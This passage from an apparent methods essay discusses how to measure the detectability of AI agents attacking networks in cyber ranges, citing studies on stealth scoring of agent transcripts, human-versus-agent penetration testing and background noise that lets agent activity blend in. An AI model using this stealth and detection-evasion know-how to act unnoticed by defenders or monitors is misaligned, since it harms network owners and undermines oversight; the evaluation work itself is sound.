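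The time to detection depends on the defender as well as the attacker. In the last row, alias2-mini was monitoring the internal network while the attack happened at its edge. The attacker failed there because of strong passwords and other existing protections, not because anyone noticed it. In the company network, the attacker succeeded despite thousands of recorded password attempts.

These figures can't be converted into excess events, because all the comparison runs included the attacker. The researchers acknowledge that such a noisy attacker probably made their defenders look more effective than they would be against a quieter one. Part of the noise came from the scaffold, since the agent rescanned machines after losing its earlier results. An evaluator should therefore attribute noisiness to the model and scaffold together.

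*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) measured stealth from transcripts instead. It defines "noise discipline" as avoiding actions that leave more traces without helping to reach the goal. Eight models attempted 14 tasks without being told to be stealthy. In 24.5 percent of 771 runs, the agent solved the task but failed the stealth test. These were about 36 percent of the solved runs.

Three language models produced that figure by judging transcripts, without any defender's telemetry, so it isn't a detection rate. The judges also failed runs for mishandling passwords or making destructive changes, which may cause very little recorded activity. Dawson and Wood report that the judges disagreed over noise discipline in particular. Counts from stored telemetry could help settle such disagreements.

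There seems to be no published comparison of how noisy agents and human testers are. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) comes close, because ten professionals and several AI systems tested the same university network of about 8,000 machines. However, the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions they would normally have stopped. The researchers left the use of defensive monitoring tools to future work.

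The study does show that human testers make noise too, since the professionals also began by scanning the network with automated tools. The researchers' own AI system, ARTEMIS, ran up to eight sub-agents at once, which could cause more traffic per hour than one person does, but not necessarily more per vulnerability found. A fair comparison would give people and agents identical copies of a range, the same time limit and the same instructions about stealth, then apply the same measures to both.

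### The problem of a quiet range

A serious objection to measuring noise in a range is that any agent looks loud when hardly anyone else is using the network. Subtracting the background doesn't solve this, because the same 1,500 excess events are much easier to notice in a quiet range than in a busy company.

One way to express the difference is to divide the excess by the standard deviation of the background. In the earlier example, this gives 1,500 / 474, about 3.2, so the total alone would look unusual. If a company's event count had a standard deviation of 50,000, the result would be 0.03, and nobody could notice the agent from the total.

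Simulated users partly correct the problem. They log in, open files and visit websites, which gives the agent's activity a background to blend into. The baseline runs show how much this background varies. But scripts tend to repeat themselves, whereas real employees forget passwords, install unusual programs and sometimes run scans for legitimate reasons. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security centres that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01 percent concerned real attacks.

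Some agents would probably be conspicuous even among 134,000 alerts a day, or 93 a minute. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes, or 130 a minute. Products count alerts differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the objection matters more for quieter agents.

For those, an evaluator could add the agent's records to a recording of a busier network and run the detection rules on both together. The addresses, accounts and times in the agent's records would have to fit the new network, or the agent would stand out because of the mismatch. With any background, the published result should include the number of simulated users and the mean and standard deviation of the baseline, so readers can judge how hard it was for the agent to go unnoticed.
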